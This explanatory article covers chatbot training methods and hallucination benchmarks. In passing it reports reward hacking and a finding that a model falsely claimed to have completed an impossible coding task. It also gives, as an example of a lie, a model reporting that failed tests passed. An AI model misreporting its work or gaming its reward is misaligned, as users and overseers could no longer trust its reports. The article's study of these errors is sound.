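# Confident Errors in Chatbots Trained on Human Preferences: False Statements, Slow Code and What Training Can Do About Them

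## How a chatbot is trained to answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. A company has trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training relies on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Chatbots trained this way can write computer programs as well as fluent prose on almost any subject, but they make two kinds of error that users can easily miss. They state falsehoods as confidently as truths, which researchers call hallucination, and they write code that gives the right output but takes far longer to run than it needs to.

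A teacher who pastes a student's essay into ChatGPT and asks "Did you write this essay?" may get a confident answer, but ChatGPT has no reliable way to tell. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the chatbot may make up an answer.

As an example of slow code, suppose a user asks a chatbot for a function that reports whether any value occurs twice in a list. The chatbot might return two nested loops that compare every pair of items. This function is correct, but on a list of 100,000 different items it makes about 5 billion comparisons. A function that records the values it has already seen needs only 100,000 look-ups. Both functions would pass a test on a list of ten items.

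Whether training causes such errors, or could cure them, depends on what each stage of training rewards.

### Learning by imitation

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and over many sentences "right", "around" and "back" become the likely continuations. The training corpus for Claude Opus 5 contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026). The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes it as a document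 generator. It continues text and has not yet learned that a question calls for an answer.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written or chosen. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Recent datasets are much bigger. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's full recipe for turning an open base model into an assistant, which used 9 million SFT examples.

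### Preference pairs and the reward model

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the developer has the model produce several answers to one prompt and asks labelers to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

The next step is to turn these verdicts into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

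$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The notation $\exp(z)$ means $e^z$, where $e$ is about 2.718. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

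The reward model is a language model whose output layer has been changed to return one number, $r$. It is trained to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

Suppose the prompt is the essay question, answer A is "Yes, I wrote this essay," and answer B is "I can't tell whether I wrote it." If the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the labeler chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, and training changes the scores only a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training changes them much more. The calculation doesn't use the fact that A is baseless, so if A fools the labeler, the reward model learns to score answers like A highly.

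The 73% figure is close to how often two of InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other (72.6%). Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgments were not used in training, and the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The score therefore estimates a judgment on which people often differ.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage of classic RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as follows:

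$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The model in training has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and the model's own answers to them. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. The starting model, normally the one that SFT produced, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

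The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it was trained on. Without the penalty, the chatbot can learn to produce text that scores highly without being good (reward hacking), or to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

How much work $\beta$ does is easy to see with the essay pair. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The policy that maximizes the objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. With the scores above:

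| $\beta$ | Share of answer A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, then, a preference that 27 labelers in 100 would not share becomes something the chatbot says practically every time.

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's results on some public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the decline by adding a term for ordinary text prediction to the training objective at this stage.

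### Direct preference optimization

RLHF means training a separate reward model and generating new text throughout the process, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both. They took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and no one can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that the chatbot can train on directly:

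$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The loss falls as the preferred answer $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to the rejected answer $y_l$ than it was in the starting model.

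Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the labeler chose A in the earlier essay pair. At the start the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. When the probability of A has risen from 20% to about 40% and that of B has fallen from 80% to about 60%, the difference inside the brackets is 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as the reward model's loss earlier. If the data contain many verdicts on this pair, split 73 to 27 in favor of A, the average loss is lowest at these probabilities. If the data contain only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as A approaches 100%. DPO takes less computation than RLHF, but it learns from the same verdicts, so the model learns directly from any mistakes the labelers make.

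### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer in place of a labeler. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run generated code through unit tests, which compare the code's output on set inputs with the expected results. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives an objective for this method that has the same form as the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, but the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. One common algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards to identify which attempts did better than the rest.

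*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages: the same answer always gets the same score, scoring takes almost no computation, and a fixed check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But the task needs an answer that a program can check, and open-ended requests for help mostly don't have one.

A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't reflect anything the tests leave out. *DCRL* (2026) describes an early system of this type, CodeRL, which rewarded programs based on whether they passed predefined tests. Under such a rule, the nested loops from the opening example earn a 1, just like the fast version, unless the tests include a large input and a time limit.

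Most current chatbots, as far as their makers disclose, go through both kinds of training. Amazon is unusually explicit about the order. Chang and colleagues run SFT first, then reinforcement learning on checked reasoning and coding problems, then several stages for following instructions and using tools, and finally RLHF. RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to game, and running it late gives the model less time to exploit it. The gains roughly matched what each stage rewarded. The coding stage raised the pass rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%, and the RLHF stage raised the win rate in a creative-writing comparison from 38.6% to 53.0%.

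*Olmo 3* (2025) describes another open recipe, with preference training followed by reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards come from checks and others from a language model acting as judge. Developers of commercial chatbots disclose less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines many reward signals for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, but doesn't give their weights. Anthropic lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5.

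Some developers depart from this approach. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum2's developers used checked rewards and skipped RLHF because every prompt in their data had a definite right answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that model's developers use checks where they can. For everything else, they have replaced the classic reward model with the chatbot itself, which judges answers against written criteria and needs only a small set of human annotations to learn how.

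### Why OpenAI called wrong answers hard to fix

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it admitted that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). The announcement contains an example, apparently by accident. In a sample conversation, a user pastes in code that includes an instruction to close a communication channel, but ChatGPT suggests that the problem may be that the channel "is never closed".

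OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix but offered no measurements for any of them, so they are best read as hypotheses.

One claim was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. This follows from the formulas above, in which only the score counts. John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, said in remarks reported by The Decoder that RLHF goes by "what's convincing, what sounds right". InstructGPT's developers had also told labelers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user before truthfulness when the two conflicted. Still, a missing source of truth does not prove that training on preferences makes a model less truthful. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its base model, though that gap includes the effect of SFT as well as RLHF. Checked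 rewards now supply a source of truth for mathematics and code, but what happens with ordinary factual questions remains open.

OpenAI's next reason was that a model trained to be more cautious declines questions it could have answered correctly. How much this matters depends on how well anything inside the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the separation were perfect, the model could decline exactly the questions it would get wrong. With no separation, declining more questions would reduce right and wrong answers in the same proportion. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it leaned towards answers that were true but uninformative, which hints at this trade-off.

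The remaining reason concerns SFT. OpenAI argued that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, whereas the demonstration reflects what the human knows. Suppose a labeler knows when a village church was built and writes down the year. If the model didn't learn that date in pretraining, the example teaches it to produce a year anyway. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, explains the argument and adds the reverse case, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act ignorant. The post also argues that reinforcement learning should counteract this, because misplaced confidence earns less reward, but only if the reward reflects what people care about.

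The source of the example answers has also changed since 2022. OpenAI now says that they come from "humans or existing models", and much of the data in Amazon's recipe contains text from other chatbots, such as DeepSeek-R1. The mismatch that OpenAI described can therefore arise between two models, when the model that wrote an example has information that the model trained to imitate it lacks.

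## What counts as a hallucination and how it is counted

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports what three popular language models answered when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, a computer scientist, co-wrote the paper. None of the models gave the right title or year. Each answer was a hallucination in the ordinary sense, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact.

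Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" should cover. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* limits it to plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors a language model can make. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, which also includes "misleading" responses. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, adds output that isn't faithful to the text the user supplied. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also includes logical inconsistency, so its definition covers some failures of reasoning.

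### Errors that resemble hallucinations

Several other failures can produce the same kind of confident sentence.

| Failure | Example | How it differs from a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning slip | The chatbot says that an 85-minute train journey starting at 9:40 ends at 10:55. | The prompt contains everything the model needs, but the sum goes wrong (the train arrives at 11:05). |
| Outdated fact | It names a company's former chief executive as the current one. | The statement was true when people wrote the training text. |
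| Popular misconception | It says that people use only 10% of their brains. | The model repeats a falsehood from its training text and invents nothing. |
| Lie | It reports that a program passed its tests, although it has registered that the program failed. | The model represents the statement as false. |
| Bullshit | It calls a hotel "perfect for every traveler". | Nothing in the process takes account of whether the statement is true, and it may be. |

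A user who sees only the answer often can't tell which of these happened, and a test with an up-to-date answer key marks the first three wrong along with the hallucinations. The difference matters to a developer fixing the error, because newer training data can replace an outdated fact but won't stop a model from inventing a dissertation title.

Under the mathematical definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a popular misconception doesn't count as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, explains that a "fact" there is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia repeated the brain myth, the myth would count as a fact. This definition lets mathematicians prove theorems about hallucination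 without first deciding what is true, but a user who reads the myth is still misinformed.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the competing definitions in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They define hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that becomes visible to the user, and they want every test to specify which "world" it uses as its reference. For example, the answer naming the former chief executive is false for today's world but correct for the world as it stood when the training text ended. Liu and colleagues also separate hallucinations from errors of planning or reward, so by their definition a chatbot that has the right information but agrees with a mistaken user, because agreement earned it reward, isn't hallucinating. However, someone outside the model sees the same false sentence in either case.

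It is also hard to distinguish a lie from an ordinary error. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the AI safety organization Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The claim was false because the task was impossible, but calling it a lie assumes that the model had registered its failure. If the model had misread its own results, the claim would be an ordinary error.

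### Whether "bullshit" is the better word

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in a 1986 essay. A liar keeps the truth in mind in order to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Bullshit "need not be false", Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The bullshitter hides what he is up to. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells the townspeople that they make their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

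Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to truth, describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its function, which is to produce text that resembles human writing, and any accuracy is a by-product. In both cases it is indifferent to truth, so they call its output "soft bullshit". "Hard bullshit" also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce this too, because its function is to seem like a speaker with beliefs and purposes of its own.

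Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" for several reasons. In psychiatry it means a perception without an external stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. The word also suggests a malfunction, but the same process produces the model's true sentences. They also worry about the word's practical effects. If people think that a chatbot misperceives its sources, they may expect better sources to fix the problem, and a company may blame the program for errors that are the company's responsibility.

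Fisher agrees that the comparison with bullshitting is broadly right but thinks the argument skips a step, because indifference seems to be a state of mind. Hicks and colleagues reply that the absence of an attitude is enough, but then it is unclear why the model counts as a speaker. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but the wind isn't bullshitting. Fisher therefore drops mental states from the definition. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a statement it hasn't assessed for truth or falsity.

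This changes the conclusion, since a developer can add a check. A model that looks up its answer before replying no longer bullshits in Fisher's sense, even if it relies on a poor source and its answer is false. A model that only predicts the words "The capital of France is Paris" does bullshit, although the sentence is true. Whether an answer is bullshit therefore depends on how the model produced it, while whether it is a hallucination depends on whether it is true.

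The no-intentions half of the argument by cases would apply equally to a chatbot that never made a mistake, so it can't be used to compare models or to judge whether training has helped. The other half holds only if imitation is the system's whole function. That is a fair description of a base model, but it fits less well when a developer also uses checked rewards, which depend on whether an answer is right.

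Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, offers a more recent rebuttal. He considers Fisher's reply and two others at best partial, and argues that the case against ChatGPT has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He also presents evidence that the rhetoric of bullshit undermines efforts in education to reduce harm from these tools.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes the idea measurable with a "Bullshit Index" of a model's indifference to truth. It also looks for four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Its main test contains 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants. The concept of bullshit is worth keeping because a count of false statements would miss paltering. For counting errors, though, "hallucination" is easier to use, because a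 grader can compare an answer with evidence without judging the model's intent.

### Contradicting the prompt, the world or a source

Suppose a user pastes in a lease with a 30-day notice period, and the chatbot's summary gives 60 days. Anyone with the lease can see the mistake. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls this kind of error an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Those two standards can conflict, since the brain myth agrees with plenty of training text but contradicts reality.

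Cossio also distinguishes faithfulness (sticking to the input) from factuality (being correct). If a user asks for a summary of an article that places Mount Everest in Bolivia, a faithful summary repeats the error, while one that changes the location to Asia without comment is more factual but less faithful. The 21% figure for InstructGPT in the previous section measures faithfulness, so an added detail counted against the model even if it was true.

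A citation can be wrong because its source doesn't exist or because the source exists but doesn't support the claim, and the second error takes much more work to find. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions an early case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting research with invented legal cases that they believed were real. A search for the case names would have exposed the problem. If the cases had existed but not supported the claims, someone would have had to read the judgments. Some citations combine both errors. Hicks and colleagues recount an early test in which ChatGPT gave five references with titles that didn't exist, beside database numbers that belonged to real papers on other subjects.

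### Cases that strain the definition

**A lucky guess.** A user asks for an obscure researcher's birthday, and a model that has never seen the date replies "March 7". About one in 365 such guesses is right. A right guess has no more support than a wrong one, so it is still a hallucination if the term means an unsupported statement. It is also a hallucination in the framework that *Innovation* describes, provided that the date is absent from the source of the training documents. However, a test with an answer key marks it correct. This hardly changes the results for birthdays, but on yes-or-no questions about half of all blind guesses would be marked correct.

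A **hedged falsehood**, such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain" when the year was 1921, isn't a hallucination under a strict reading, because the model hasn't presented it as fact. Tests are often harsher. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge in which "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer, so a wrong year counts as incorrect with or without the hedge. This rule has some merit, because otherwise a model could avoid every penalty by adding "I think" to every answer.

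If a chatbot says that smoking causes lung cancer and cites a paper that doesn't exist, the medical claim is true, but the implied claim that the paper exists is a hallucination. Whether the whole answer passes depends on whether the grader checks the citation.

**A falsehood the user ordered.** Fisher argues that when users ask for fiction, they don't expect reliable information, so the output isn't the kind of thing that can be true or false. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT supplied one, set in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. Had she asked for a comic story about John Major and a pond, the same paragraphs would have been a satisfactory answer. What made them a hallucination was that she had asked for a fact. (A month later the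 same prompt produced a reply that no such event was on record, though other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.)

### How the denominator changes the result

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model puts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

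If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, Jackson and colleagues calculate:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

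When GPT-5.5 appeared, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gave its accuracy as 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and its hallucination rate as 86%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, not the share of all its answers that were false. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives the model's net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as 20. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions. It failed to get 43% right, and 37/43 is 86%.

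Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's competing model, had a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36.18%. If $c$ is its percentage correct, then its percentage wrong is $c - 26$, which equals $0.3618 \times (100 - c)$. Solving for $c$ shows that the model answered about 46% of the questions correctly and 20% wrongly. The same calculation works for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
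|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |

(The rows don't all add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Opus 4.7 answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but scored higher, because it left many more unanswered. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost only half a point, GPT-5.5 would lead Opus 4.7 by about 38 to 36. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.65 points. The appropriate penalty might be lower than that for a person collecting ideas for a pub quiz, but it is surely far higher for a lawyer preparing a court filing.

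Someone who has already received a definite answer may want to know what share of such answers are wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, the share is 37 out of 94, or 39%, for GPT-5.5 and about 30% for Opus 4.7. This gap is much narrower than the one between 86% and 36%.

The hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions a model doesn't get right, can rise when the model improves. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 20, has a rate of 30/50, or 60%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it declined and still gets the same 30 wrong, its rate rises to 30/35, or 86%.

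Abstaining more lowers the hallucination rate, and it doesn't have to reduce the number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Accuracy was unchanged, while the share of questions attempted fell from 82% to 70%, the hallucination rate fell from 61% to 36%, and the net score rose from 14 to 26. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 32% of all questions to 20%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in attempts. Because these are two different models, the figures don't prove that Opus 4.7 declined exactly the questions that Opus 4.6 got wrong, but they do show that the trade-off between caution and correct answers isn't fixed.

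A model that declined everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues admit that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. No real model came close, as the lowest attempt rate was 42%.

Even one organization can use "hallucination" in two ways. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, reports that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Here hallucinating means answering wrongly, so these models gave more wrong answers than right ones and had negative net scores. This comparison doesn't use the denominator of the hallucination rate.

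These percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which alone lowered most models' net scores. The lowest hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, so the April figures are out of date.

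### Grading a long answer claim by claim

A one-line answer is either right or wrong, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, most of them true. Evaluators commonly have a language model split a long answer into short claims that make sense on their own, so that "he emerged smiling" becomes "John Major emerged from a pond smiling". A checker then looks for evidence on each claim in a reference text or through a web search. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

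ChatGPT's pond story contains at least five claims: John Major was prime minister in the summer of 1992, he fell into a pond, photographers captured the scene, he came out smiling, and he later joked about it in interviews. Only the first has support, so 80% of these claims fail. If the program that splits the text into claims treats the whole incident as one claim, the same story has two claims and 50% fail. Comparisons between models are only fair if the evaluator splits all the answers the same way, and even then one invented event can count as several errors.

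The error rate for long answers also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or 45%, chance of containing at least one falsehood. An evaluator can truthfully report an error rate of 2% per claim or 45% per answer. The rate per claim also falls if the model pads its answer with obvious truths.

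Some evaluators fail any work that contains a serious falsehood. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Three judges grade each document criterion by criterion, and the evaluation also checks the document against the source files for the task. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

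Automatic graders also make mistakes. A checker may reject a true claim because its sources are incomplete, and a language model that has learned a popular misconception may approve answers that repeat it. A vague question can make a right answer look wrong. When Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience, they used a program to revise or remove such questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many good answers, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

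They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders better than the three alternatives they tried. They also ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found almost no variation in the net score. The result is therefore repeatable, but it could still be wrong if the grader makes the same mistakes every time. If the grader wrongly rejected one in 20 of GPT-5.5's correct answers, the hallucination rate would rise only from 86% to about 87%. The net score would fall from 20 to about 14, because each mistake removes a correct answer and adds a wrong one.

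## What tests of current chatbots find

OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of about 1% for its GPT-5 models on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) quote that figure, but when they asked GPT-5 about academic research, 91% of the claims they sampled were false or unsupported by the source it cited. GPT-5 had no web search in either test. The two results hardly contradict each other, because the second test covered more obscure topics and applied a stricter rule about sources.

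### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test from the previous section, tests models on difficult factual questions without a search tool. Jackson and colleagues ran it on 36 models at its launch in November 2025. Only Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, and Grok 4 to 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right but came first, with a net score of 4.8, because it guessed less.

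Jackson and colleagues found Opus 4.1 strongest in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Scores rose quickly after that. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same version of the test with a net score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, according to the running results that Jackson and colleagues publish with their company. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1.

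| Model | Version and date | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

(The wrong answers, Fable 5.1's hallucination rates and Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy follow from the published figures by the formulas in the previous section.)

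The first two rows use the same version, so they show how much the best models changed in ten months. The share of right answers nearly doubled, but the share of wrong answers fell only from 31% to 24%. Most of the gain in right answers corresponds to questions that the older model declined or answered in part. The hallucination rate rose only because its denominator shrank.

Rows from different versions aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, and lacks the easiest ones. Fable 5.1 scores three points higher on version 1.1, but this doesn't mean that the model improved, because only the questions changed.

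On version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 (net score 48) and Fable 5.1. It gets fewer answers right than Fable 5.1, but it is wrong on about 5% of all questions, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers are wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable 5.1's.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the 4% hallucination rate mentioned earlier, the lowest on version 1.1. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In September, the lowest rate on the old version was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, so a rate that low is weak evidence of knowledge.

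A model could also score well by memorizing the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Artificial Analysis compared scores on the public and private questions across 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with the average score 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign of substantial memorization. Changes in grading are a smaller concern. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its main index in August and reported slightly higher scores on the tests it updated. A difference of a point or two between dates may therefore come from the graders rather than the chatbots.

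The test also doesn't measure how a chatbot performs with a search engine, or without the instruction to answer only when confident. Most users have a chatbot that can search, and don't give it that instruction.

### Long answers with sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, published in February 2026, to be closer to real use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a man on trial for assault said, the night before the attack, that he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After each of the chatbot's first two answers, a second language model playing the user asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

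For the three text subjects, a program extracts claims from each answer and looks up the cited sources. It reads web pages and PDFs in full, whereas the checker built for LongFact read only search engine snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference fails or if the source doesn't support the content. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA actually requires answers that don't change over time.

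Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for these the judge checks the whole answer. It fails the answer if the code installs or imports a package, calls a function or uses an option that doesn't exist. For example, `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` looks plausible, but pandas, a popular Python library, has no such function.

These are the percentages for some of the strongest models in the test:

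| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

The average mixes two units, because the first three columns give the share of checked claims that failed, while the programming column gives the share of whole answers that failed.

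Reading the columns one at a time is safer. To save money, Fan and colleagues also used only 100 of the 250 questions in each text subject, with up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject.

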